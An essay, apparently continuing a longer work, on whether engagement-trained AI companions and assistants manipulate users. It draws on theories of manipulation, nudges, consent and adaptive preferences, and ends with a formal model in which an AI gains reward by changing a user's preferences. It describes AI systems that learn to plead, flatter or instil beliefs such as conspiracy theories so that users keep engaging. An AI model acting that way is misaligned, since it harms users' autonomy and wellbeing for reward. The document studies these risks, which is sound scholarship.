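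The drawback is that the definition is very broad. An applicant who wears a good suit to an interview probably chose it because it impresses people, without caring whether it reveals a reason to hire him, so he would count as manipulating the interviewer. Klenk can accept this, because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and thinks that manipulation is often permissible. But then finding that a company manipulated its users shows only that its conduct needs a closer look.

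### Nudges, defaults and feeds that adapt

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for using the middle ground deliberately, through nudges. A nudge changes people's choices predictably by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing its cost much. In their best-known example, which Lichtenberg (2016) discusses in *For Your Own Good*, Carolyn runs a cafeteria and puts the fruit and vegetables at the front of the line because people then eat more of them. Defaults can have a larger effect. In one retirement plan, the share of employees who saved rose from 49% to 86% when the employer began enrolling them automatically while letting them opt out.

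Many nudges rely on inertia or inattention, which critics say bypasses reasoning. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that only rational persuasion fully respects people's sovereignty over their own choices, and that someone who shapes a choice on purpose imposes their will on the chooser. They would prefer a school cafeteria to put up signs with nutritional information rather than arrange the food to influence what students choose.

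The standard reply is that some presentation of the options is unavoidable. With or without signs, the food has to go in some order, and any order, even a random one, will affect what people take. Lichtenberg adds that it is often unclear what would be against a diner's will, since the same person wants both the cake and a long life.

This reply proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't help bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. He can't excuse that bump by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Carolyn's influence is easier to defend, but only because most of her customers share her purpose.

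Susser and colleagues consider only some nudges manipulative. They don't count a nutrition label as manipulative, since it is open and helps people think. Arranging the food in a cafeteria to influence what people choose is plausibly manipulative, because it is meant to work without people noticing, though a large enough benefit might justify it.

Researchers can also check a fixed default by comparing its results with what people choose when there is no default. In an online experiment on organ donation that Lichtenberg reports, 42% of participants agreed to donate when they had to opt in, and 82% remained donors when they had to opt out. When the form had no default and participants had to choose, 79% chose to donate. The opt-out result was therefore much closer to what people decided when they had to think about it.

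A feed or a chat reply is harder to check in this way. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudging that draws on large amounts of data and keeps adjusting itself. A pension default is the same for every employee and stays in place long enough for a union or a journalist to examine it, and an employee can opt out with a single decision. An adaptive feed shows each person something different and changes with each reaction, so even resisting one suggestion supplies data for choosing the next.

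The argument that influence is unavoidable is also weaker here. A feed has to put some post first, but a platform can sort posts by date rather than by what has kept a particular user up at night. Similarly, the app has to say something when Daniel says goodbye, but it could just say "good night".

### When nobody meant to manipulate anyone

Now suppose nobody at the company wrote the app's plea to Daniel. The company trained the app to keep conversations going, and it learned to plead because pleading scored well in training. Most of the definitions above refer to someone's intention, and here it is not obvious whose that would be.

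In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four ways in which definitions of manipulation differ.

- Incentives. A training setup contains an influence incentive if changing the user is part of the best-scoring behavior. A recommender that earns points for viewing time, for example, might do well by drawing people into a long video series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it.
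- Intent. A system intends an effect, in this sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior will serve its objective. Carroll and colleagues don't mean that it has a mind. They want to separate a systematic pattern from an accident.
- Covertness. This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
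- Harm. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply this we have to know how they would have changed anyway, since people's tastes and opinions shift without any help from a machine.

None of the four criteria is a simple test. A system can have an incentive but never act on it because it lacks the data or training. Intent is hard to measure in a model whose workings even its designers don't understand. If we objected to every influence regardless of harm or intent, we would have to object to a mathematics tutor that builds its pupils' confidence.

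Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Daniel is a counterexample. He knew what the plea was for and didn't welcome it, but he wasn't coerced, because he could close the program with one tap.

Their treatment of incentives is more useful for judging companies. A single recommendation can't make anyone addicted, they point out, but a recommender optimized over many steps might have the opportunity. Several platforms have considered moving to longer-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait, and that change could reward slower kinds of manipulation that are harder to detect. Staff decisions can create the same pressure. Even if each version of a system learns only from short-term reactions, a company that repeatedly retrains it and keeps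 the more profitable versions is selecting for whatever made them profitable. OpenAI's release of HH, the version of ChatGPT that users were more likely to return to, shows how a company can select for flattery without anyone asking for it.

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that manipulation is the wrong concept for such cases. In his example, Alice sees photographs of her friends' parties on a social network, feels dissatisfied with her quiet evenings and then clicks on an advertisement for a concert. The network's algorithm has learned that people like her tend to click at such moments. Manipulation in the standard sense requires a manipulative intention, and Graff considers three places where one might be found.

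The intention to manipulate might belong to the company, its employees or the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and its public statements are too carefully controlled to be good evidence of them. Each employee may truthfully deny having foreseen the result. Whether algorithms have intentions is so controversial that Graff doesn't want a case for regulation to depend on it.

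Jessica Pepp and her co-authors have tried to keep the concept of manipulation without requiring intention. They propose that an influence can be manipulation only if its tendency to have that effect helps to explain why it occurred. If Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert while she is feeling insecure, he hasn't manipulated her, because he would have sent the same message anyway, whereas the advertisement appeared because such advertisements work on people who feel insecure. Graff thinks this proposal is broadly right but hard to apply, since often nobody can explain why a neural network produced a particular output.

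He proposes a test based on risk instead, on which an influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. If a badly maintained building collapses on its tenants, we can fault the housing company without asking what it intended. We can also say that someone wrongly exposed people to asbestos without proving that it caused a particular cancer.

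Graff describes two ways in which autonomy can suffer. People may act on considerations that aren't good reasons, such as false news, or they may act on real but passing reasons that don't fit their own plans. For example, Alice had meant to spend her evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead does her no damage, but if an algorithm reaches her in the same mood every week, she may never learn French and may end up with a life she didn't plan. Graff doesn't say whether we should call this manipulation.

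His argument is strongest for the period before a company knows what its system is doing. Once staff have seen the pleading messages and the figures for how long people stay afterwards, keeping those messages is a decision, and the missing intention is easier to identify. Klenk's definition may apply even earlier, because it requires only that the company aim at longer conversations and not care how training achieves them.

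Two other proposals also don't require a manipulator's intention. In his 2022 chapter, Klenk focuses on the person influenced and holds that behavior is manipulated when an injustice explains it. He argues that Othello would have been no less a victim if Iago had been a robot. Applying this account requires a theory of which influences are unjust, and that is what is disputed in Daniel's case. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt compare manipulation by engagement-maximizing systems to collective action, which may not match any participant's intentions.

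Some philosophers accept that automated influence can be manipulative but question how seriously it wrongs individuals. In their view, manipulation is more serious the more likely it is to succeed and the more it worsens people's choices. Targeted advertising is less serious by both measures, since it rarely changes any one person's behavior and has the least effect on important decisions. These philosophers are more troubled by the combined effect of small influences across a population, and by the power this gives to a few companies.

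That view is reasonable for advertisements, but it is less reassuring for AI companions and assistants. They can talk to the same person every day for years, so small effects on that person can add up.

### The verdicts on Daniel's app

The table applies each test to both versions of the case.

| Test | An employee wrote the plea | Training produced it, and nobody chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation if Daniel understands the tactic; manipulation if the company hid how it targeted him | Not manipulation, because nobody intended the influence |
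| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Manipulation, since the writer knew that the guilt was misplaced | Not manipulation, though his guilt is just as misplaced |
| Pressure short of coercion | Manipulation, but mild | Unclear: he feels the same pressure, but nobody set out to apply it |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Manipulation, if he stayed against his own judgment | Probably manipulation, since the plea works through the same lapse |
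| Carelessness about reasons | Manipulation, if the writer cared only whether it worked | Manipulation, if the company wanted longer conversations and didn't care how it got them |
| Explained by its effect (Pepp and co-authors) | May be manipulation | May be manipulation, since training favored the plea for its effect |
| Risk to autonomy (Graff) | Wrong if the risk was predictable and avoidable, whatever we call it | The same |

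Daniel's evening is the same in both columns, so a regulator deciding whether the company did something wrong has good reason to prefer a test that doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence. Daniel's consent depends on how the plea affected his decision.

### When manipulation voids consent

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. If manipulation is defined broadly, it can't always invalidate consent. A surgeon who adopts a soothing manner only because it calms patients may count as a manipulator under Klenk's definition, but his operations aren't assaults, as they would be if his patients' consent were invalid.

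Framing effects are a good test because they can change a decision without any false statement. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Hanna argued in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (2011) that if a patient would agree under the first description but not the second, the patient's consent has no bearing on whether the surgeon may proceed. Eric Chwang took a milder view in *Consent's Been Framed* (2016). He argued that framing can invalidate consent if ignorance can, but that a doctor can fix the problem by removing the framing effect, much as a doctor can fix ignorance by giving information.

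Chwang's view is more practical, since hardly any important decision would count as valid under Hanna's if many people are open to framing. The obvious solution is to give the patient both figures and see whether she still agrees. Feinberg similarly holds that a drunk man's agreement counts if he repeats it when sober. Giving both figures doesn't fully solve the problem, because one has to come first, and the order could also influence her.

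A case that Lichtenberg takes from the legal scholar William Simon shows that small changes in how advice is presented can change a decision. Simon was defending Mrs. Jones, a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident, and she had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. He went through the advantages and then the disadvantages, and ended by saying that accepting "wouldn't be total justice", which left her ready to refuse. Mrs. Jones accepted the deal after a more experienced colleague mentioned the same considerations in a different order, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail and left out the remark about justice.

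Neither lawyer lied to Mrs. Jones, and both were trying to help. It would be harsh to say that she never validly accepted the deal, even though she would have answered differently if it had been presented another way. She knew what she was agreeing to, and she had heard both versions before she decided.

The literature on deception suggests a stricter test. Tom Dougherty argued in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013) that a person's consent is invalid if the other party deceived them about a deal-breaker, meaning any fact that would have led them to refuse. Traditional legal doctrine is more lenient, and treats fraud about what the person is agreeing to as more damaging to consent than fraud about their reasons for agreeing. Under both approaches, a deception that made no difference to the decision would not invalidate consent.

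Manipulation voids consent most clearly when it changes a person's decision by concealing or distorting something important about what they are accepting. If a salesman lies about a car's mileage, the buyer can reasonably say that he never agreed to buy that car. Flattery and pleading often hide nothing about what is on offer. A man flattered into buying a car that is exactly as described may have reason to regret it, but he did agree to buy it. When manipulation works only on a person's mood, the consent usually stands, though under Feinberg's sliding standard we should tolerate less of it as the stakes rise, as with a marriage proposal or a large loan.

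It also matters who is relying on the consent, because someone who deliberately creates a defect in another person's decision is badly placed to use that decision as a defence. Suppose the surgeon in the framing case said "90% survival" out of habit and the patient agreed. He has a better claim to have acted on her permission than a colleague who, in an identical conversation, chose those words because he knew she would otherwise refuse.

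Daniel's first late evening, then, is mostly a matter for regret. He knew what he was agreeing to, he lost forty minutes of sleep, and he could have left. But he consented to staying, and it doesn't follow that he consented to the plea. He can accept responsibility for being tired the next day and still complain that the company played on his guilt. The argument from consent leaves out this possibility because it covers only whether people accepted the harm, not whether someone wronged them in getting them to accept it.

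But over hundreds of such evenings, the company may learn more about Daniel's choices than he knows himself. Suppose, with invented figures, that it randomly sends half its users a plain "good night" and the other half a plea, and that 30% of the first group stay and 45% of the second. Then at least 15 in every 100 users would stay after a plea but not after a plain goodbye, which is at least a third of those who stay after the plea. The company can't identify these users, but it would be dishonest to present everyone who stayed after the plea as simply wanting to talk.

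Daniel can't run that experiment on himself, because he sees only the replies the app gives him, while Mrs. Jones could hear both lawyers before deciding. If the pleas have helped make him dependent, and the company knew this and didn't tell him, it has concealed something that might well have led him to delete the app in the first month. On Dougherty's test, his continued use would then not be valid consent to the dependence.

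The charge of manipulation is harder to prove in Maya's case. Her assistant never pleaded with her, and nothing in the story shows that anyone deceived her. Its developer trains it partly on users' ratings and selects versions partly by how many people return. Klenk would count this as manipulation if the developer didn't care whether well-rated answers gave her good reasons. If the training also gives real weight to accuracy and sound advice, "didn't care" is too strong, but Maya has no way of knowing how much weight they get.

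## Approval that comes from preferences the system has changed

Nobody lied to Maya or pleaded with her, and she says she is glad, so her own word is now the company's best defence. But two years with the assistant may have changed the standard she judges by. Suppose that when she started, she cared more about making up her own mind than about being calm, and that using the assistant gradually reversed those priorities. She would then be pleased with the result whether or not the change had done her any good. This is the circularity problem: if using a system produces the preference for using it, the user's later approval can't by itself show that the change was acceptable.

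On the day she wrote to her landlord, Maya might have been dismayed to learn that she would later ask a program what to say to her own sister, and said she would rather stay anxious. The later Maya might reply that her younger self was worn out by worry and didn't know what she was missing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar disagreement. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

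Some invented figures show how little Maya's approval proves. Suppose that 95% of users are glad afterwards if the change was good for them, and that 90% are glad even if it was bad for them, because it altered what they wanted. If we initially think the two possibilities are equally likely, learning that Maya is glad should raise our probability that the change was good for her from 50% to only about 51%. If she complained instead, the probability that it was bad for her would rise to about 67%. A complaint from a changed user is therefore much better evidence than praise. The change may still have been good for Maya, but we need other evidence to find out.

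Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether the people nudged would think themselves better off afterwards, if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021), gives a counterexample. Pettigrew imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child, and that his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. He comes to love the child. When officials reveal what they did, he is happy that they did it, so the nudge passes the test.

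### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster studied an older form of the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. He thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, yet if all that matters is satisfying wants, he loses nothing by going without them. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form by adjusting what they want to what is available. The preface to the 2016 edition describes the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit. Anything we did would then satisfy people, so the advice to satisfy their preferences wouldn't help us choose what to do.

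Whether Maya is like the fox depends on what happened first. She may have lost the ability to weigh decisions by herself and then concluded that it had never been worth much. That would be sour grapes, except that the assistant also helped cause the loss. Or she may have tried relying on the assistant, liked the calm, and so learned something about an option she had. She could describe either history in the same words. One way to tell them apart would be to restore her ability and see whether the preference lasted, since the fox would presumably want the grapes again if someone lowered the vine.

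Elster approved of adjusting preferences through what he called character planning, in which people who know their limits deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as an injured violinist might set out to love teaching. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a sound way to separate character planning from sour grapes. Elster called sour grapes a "purely causal process", but character planning has causes too. He also said that sour grapes happens behind the person's back, but so does the formation of most wants, including hunger and the desire for sleep.

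Colburn's own answer is that a preference isn't independent if its explanation is covert, meaning that it would no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. In an example he borrows, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. They think they want it because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they either find other reasons for wanting it or disown the craving. Similarly, the fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour once he realizes he believes it only because they are too high.

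This condition works better for identifying preferences produced by trickery than those produced by habit. Many people know how an app got them into the habit of opening it and still open it. Maya might likewise keep using her assistant after learning how its developer chose between versions. If so, the explanation for her preference didn't have to be hidden from her, and the preference meets the condition. Colburn leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough for independence, and cases like hers suggest that it isn't.

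### Wanting to want it

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt examined what people think of their own wants. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stop wanting it. A willing addict is content with the craving and, according to the summary *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get the craving back if it faded. Preferences like these, about which preferences to have or how they may change, are meta-preferences. Gerald Dworkin built a theory of autonomy on this idea, in which autonomous people can reflect on their wants and accept or try to change them in light of higher-order wants.

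Frankfurt's distinction explains why we take seriously the man who wants to be asleep by eleven but chats until one. He wishes the late-night urge away, so he resembles the unwilling addict. The distinction helps much less with Maya's case, because she is glad to be someone who values calm. Pettigrew points out that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. He now prefers to have a childless man's preferences, but if he became a father, he would prefer to have a father's. Appealing to second-order preferences only raises the same problem again, because we still have to decide whether to consult the earlier or the later ones.

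Higher-order wants can also be less trustworthy than the wants they judge. Colburn discusses a case by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Most of us would trust her dislike of washing the dishes over her wish to be obedient. Maya may similarly feel a flash of irritation at having to ask the assistant about her sister, and attribute it to old pride. Under Dworkin's theory, she should get rid of the irritation, but it may be the last sign of something she used to care about.

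### How the want came about

Historical theories hold that two people can want the same things, and approve of wanting them, while only one of them is living by her own values. A well-known case by the philosopher Alfred Mele supports this. Ann is a philosopher who became devoted to her work over many years, while her equally gifted colleague Beth prefers a more relaxed life. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. The next morning, the two women have the same values, and each approves of hers on reflection. If Beth's devotion is less her own than Ann's, the reason must be how she acquired it.

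In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) turned this thought into a test with three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

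Christman's test partly avoids relying on approval that the system itself produced, because it depends on how Maya would have responded while her preference was still changing. If, in her third month, she would have cut down on using the assistant after learning how often she consulted it before making decisions and how the developer chooses between versions of it, then the preference she has after two years fails the test, however much she approves of it now.

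Someone who would resist a sudden change in her preferences may still let a slow one happen. Suppose the importance Maya gives to deciding for herself starts at 100 and falls by 4 points a month, and she would resist a fall of more than 10 points in any month. She would never resist, yet after two years only 4 points would be left, which she would never have accepted at the start. Asking her at the start about the whole two years would avoid this problem, but it would also commit us to saying that many parents don't live by their own values, because they too would once have rejected the preferences they now have.

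One test is to tell Maya now how her preferences arose and see whether she still approves. The philosopher Robert Young proposed something like this in 1980. Christman replies that conditioning can be strong enough to make people identify with a desire even after they learn where it came from. He adds that having desires that all fit together is no reassurance, since a manipulator could arrange that for an entire life. A company that explains itself to Maya after two years therefore protects her much less than if it had done so in the first week.

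In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) apply the historical approach to people who make decisions with AI support. As a modest minimum, they propose that a person should be able to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits who she is. Maya barely meets this minimum, because she has noticed that she is calmer but not that she cares less about making up her own mind.

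### Weighing earlier and later selves

Some philosophers would give both Mayas a say instead of choosing which one to believe. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Derek Parfit argued that a person's psychological connections to her past are a matter of degree, and that her past commitments bind her less as those connections weaken. In his best-known case, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, because he believes that losing his ideals would make him someone else. When he asks her to revoke it in middle age, many readers feel that she owes something to the young man she made the promise to.

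The young Russian foresaw the change and arranged a defence against it. Maya did neither, so she has no document for anyone to enforce. In some cases, the earlier self also seems to be the one who is wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then find that he hated the life. An assistant that served only his initial wishes would lead him into that life.

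Pettigrew wants a compromise between the selves. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a collective made up of earlier and later selves with different values. Whoever is deciding now decides for the whole group. The value of each possible life is then a weighted average:

value of a life = Σ (weight of each self × how much that self values the life)

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, works through cases with two selves, in which the present self gets three times the weight of the future one. In such a case, Maya might start out valuing a life of deciding for herself at 12 and a life of relying on the assistant at 8. If she never comes to rely on it, her values stay the same, so deciding for herself scores 12. If she does come to rely on it and then values that life at 40, reliance scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 40 = 16, so she ought to choose it even though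 she would now prefer not to. If she would come to value it at only 20, reliance would score 11, and she ought to refuse.

The break-even point is 24, which should worry anyone applying the formula to a product, because a company could make an unacceptable dependence acceptable by making the later Maya a little more enthusiastic. As long as the later self has any weight, some degree of enthusiasm will be enough. Pettigrew accepts a parallel result for parenthood: on his figures, the government may nudge him into adopting because he will love being a father so much. He does let people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. It would be natural to let them also discount a self whose enthusiasm someone else produced for profit, but we would then have to know how the enthusiasm arose, which is the question the historical theories address.

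The formula is more useful against a different mistake, which is to assume that someone who prefers the assistant both before and after relying on it must be better off with it. Suppose Maya had been keen from the start, valuing life with the assistant at 128 and life without it at 120. After two years of reliance she values everything less, putting life with it at 12 and life without it at 8. She prefers the assistant at both times, so asking her twice would clear the company. But the weighted value of the reliant life is ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and without the assistant she would have had 120. These are Pettigrew's figures for a man who adopts a child, finds the life disappointing and still wouldn't go back. Dependence can easily look like this, because people may dread losing something that has made their lives worse. A survey that only asked users whether they would give up the assistant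 would count Maya as satisfied.

The weights are harder to determine. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and how they have chosen before, but admits that many people have never decided how much their future selves count. Until they do, the formula can't be applied to them. A user who decides this in conversation with the assistant faces the same circularity as before, because the assistant can influence the weights used to judge its effect on the user's preferences.

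### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can make an informed choice to become someone different. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, she imagines that a single painless bite would permanently turn you into a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and your friends' enthusiasm reflects the preferences of vampires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that both teaches something only the experience can teach and changes the person's core preferences or goals. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

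The recommendations of contented long-term users deserve the same caution as those of the vampires. In other ways Maya's choice was easier than Paul's cases, because she already knew what it was like to ask for advice and could have stopped after a week. But she had no sign that she was making a large choice. Paul concludes that people facing a transformative choice should ask themselves whether they want to discover who they will become. A new user could ask herself this if she knew that two years of daily use might change what she cared about, even though nobody could tell her how it would feel. So Paul's argument does not excuse a company from telling users that such a change is possible.

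In *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), the psychologist Paul Bloom disagrees with L. A. Paul mainly over how far data about other people should guide such choices. L. A. Paul accepts that data help, but thinks that deciding by statistics alone leaves out what people most want to know, which is what the experience would be like for them. For reliance on AI, the statistics may be the better guide. The number of heavy users who can still weigh a job offer without AI doesn't depend on whether they are pleased with how they have changed, so using it avoids the circularity of judging a system by preferences it has shaped.

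If Paul is right, the problem extends well beyond AI. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that informed consent is inadequate for medical decisions of this kind, which patients make with clinicians who have more power and expertise. Doctors still treat these patients, and we are reassured partly by their duty to act for the patient's good, whatever the patient has signed. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, revisit the test Sunstein devised with Thaler and conclude that it gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. Maya might have been just as glad of her life if she had never installed the app, in which case her gladness would be no reason to prefer one life to the other.

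### Teachers, friends and therapists

The circularity problem may seem to discredit too much. A fourteen-year-old who thinks poetry is a waste of time may be grateful at thirty to the teacher who made her read it. Patients sometimes resent therapy for months before they are glad of it, and friends often change each other's tastes and loyalties without asking permission. In each case the approval comes from the person who has changed, so if the circularity problem discredits Maya's approval, it should discredit theirs too. The earlier Maya wasn't neutral either, since her attachment to independence was also shaped by something, perhaps her parents or films. Always siding with the earlier self would also mean opposing the changes in preference that come with growing up.

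The objection refutes the view that a change is wrong because the earlier self would have refused it. But it doesn't restore the argument from consent, because we trust teachers and therapists partly because we know something about how they work and what they want, not only because their pupils and patients are grateful. Four features seem to matter, and none depends on what the changed person now prefers.

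One test is openness, or whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. A therapist can explain her method at the first appointment, and it will still work. A friend who changes your taste in music rarely announces it beforehand, but he could do so without spoiling the effect. Influence that would fail if people knew about it, as in the example of the cinema's ice cream, is suspect for the reason Colburn gives. Openness is not enough by itself, since a cult could describe its methods to recruits and still wear them down.

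We can also ask whether the change responded to reasons. The pupil who came to love poetry can usually point to things in the poems that she had missed before, and if the poems had been bad, a good teacher would have let her conclude that. For Maya, the question is whether the assistant would have helped her toward making her own decisions if that had been better for her. An assistant rewarded only for return visits would have done so only by luck. But responding to reasons can't be a strict requirement, because parents don't come to love their children by weighing reasons, and we don't think less of their love for that.

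A third feature is whether the person can go back. Mele argued, in a point that *Beyond History* takes up, that full autonomy depends on more than how a want began. The person must also be autonomous in continuing to have it and in how it affects her behavior. Stopping use is easier than undoing its effects on values. Buijsman and colleagues think that people can sometimes recover lost skills by doing without the AI system, but that altered values are harder to detect and repair because the new values make it harder to return to the old ones. A month without the assistant would help Maya test her preference, since one sustained only by daily use should start to fade. She would have to expect some discomfort in the first days and not mistake it for her considered opinion. Some good changes are irreversible. Nobody can choose to forget how to read, but we teach children to read because we are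 very sure that it is good for them. As with Feinberg's standard for voluntariness, reversibility matters more the less sure we are that a change is good.

The influencer's stake in the outcome bears most directly on the circularity problem. In the invented figures at the beginning, 90% of people would be glad even if the change had been bad for them. That is plausible where somebody has selected an influence because it produces gladness, but much less plausible for a school, which gains little from its former pupils' feelings about poetry. If poetry had harmed them, we would expect many of them to say so. If only 30% would be glad after a bad change, and still 95% after a good one, then hearing that a former pupil was glad should raise the probability that the change was good from 50% to 76%.

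Therapists have a stake too, because they charge by the session. But they also have professional codes, and a patient who no longer needs them counts as a success. Maya's developer has no comparable reason to be pleased if she leaves, and it can measure what brings her back and train on it. This doesn't prove that she was harmed, because people also come back to things that are good for them. But of the four features, one (the stake) clearly counts against her case, and another partly does, because she can't find out how much weight ratings and return visits had. Nobody has checked the other two. Her approval therefore deserves less weight than the grateful pupil's.

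### Preferences about how preferences change

These features come from outside Maya. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) would give the person concerned more of the decision. They call for a new field of research into how AI changes preferences, and argue that its ethics must take account of meta-preferences, such as a wish to be rid of a racist instinct. They treat preferences about the process separately, as preference-change preferences. For example, someone might be content to become more patient but not to have a program make her so without her knowledge.

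Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Following Colburn, they count it as manipulation when people can't correctly understand why they have a preference because they were unaware of the process that caused it. They also consider induced addiction unacceptable, but learning and character planning permissible. They think people have strong reason to want influences on their preferences to be free of manipulation, to serve their best interests and to help them toward their own goals.

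Their proposal improves on the common standard of what people would want after calm, fully informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues observe that this standard is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are most emotional. The proposal is also demanding. Because behavior shapes preferences, almost any product that people use daily will change what they want to some extent, and a company can't ask permission for each effect. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to be more independent would not automatically outweigh two years of real relief.

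Meta-preferences are also as open to influence as any others, so it matters when we ask about them. Before her first message, Maya could have written down that she would be happy to become calmer but not to stop talking things over with her sister. (Whether an AI system could learn and respect such wishes is partly a technical question.) The note should not bind her forever. Pettigrew objects to theories that give "the dead hand of the past" so much control, and an assistant that held everyone to their first wishes would stop them from changing for the better. But if she reread the note after two years and no longer agreed with it, she would have to explain to herself why. Her approval would be worth much more if she could say what she had learned in the meantime than if she could only say that she felt differently.

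## Mathematical models and simulations of systems that change preferences

A developer cannot stay neutral between the earlier Maya and the later one. Training an assistant requires a reward function, and if that function measures what users want, it has to measure it at a particular time. Most training methods avoid this choice by assuming that what people want stays the same. Researchers who drop that assumption can calculate how much a system would gain by changing its users' preferences. They can also train systems on simulated users and see whether the systems learn to change those users' preferences.

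### A model with changing preferences

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s and the system takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

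In their 2024 paper about Alice and her diet, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts.

- S is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects how the person rates what happens, including wants, beliefs and moods.
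- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that, after action aₜ at step t, the world is in state sₜ₊₁ and the person is in cognitive state θₜ₊₁. Because θₜ₊₁ can depend on aₜ, the system can change the person.
- Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

Every step can be scored by the standards of every cognitive state, including states the person was not in at that step. The early Maya can score the advice she will get in her second year, and the later Maya can score the first week. If one policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, the designer can use it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. The designer then has to pick an objective, U, that determines which states' scores count at each step.

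The model also defines "influence" precisely, as a difference between how a person's preferences develop under a policy and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it produces such a difference. The definition depends on specifying what doing nothing means, which is hard for a feed that has to show something.

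The breadth of θ makes consent harder to judge. Carroll and colleagues take Rθ to be whatever the best available method would report about a person's preferences at that moment, and such methods pick up hunger, mistakes and passing moods along with values. Learning a fact and losing a value can therefore look the same in the model, although only losing a value threatens a person's authenticity.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

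In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a believer or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self or keeps him that way. Ordinary Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at +10, while Bob the believer scores them at +100 and −100. Bob applies his current scores to both states, so ordinary Bob does not want to be shown the theories even if he becomes a believer.

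Suppose the objective adds up Bob's scores, with each step scored by the preferences he has at that step. The first act of influence scores −100, because ordinary Bob scores it. Each later one scores 100, because the believer scores it. Doing nothing scores 10 per step. Over two steps, constant influence totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. In general, over H steps, influence totals 100(H − 2) and doing nothing totals 10H, so influence scores higher for every horizon of three steps or more.

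Bob sincerely approves in every rating from the second step on. The record also includes his one earlier objection, but the later scores outweigh it.

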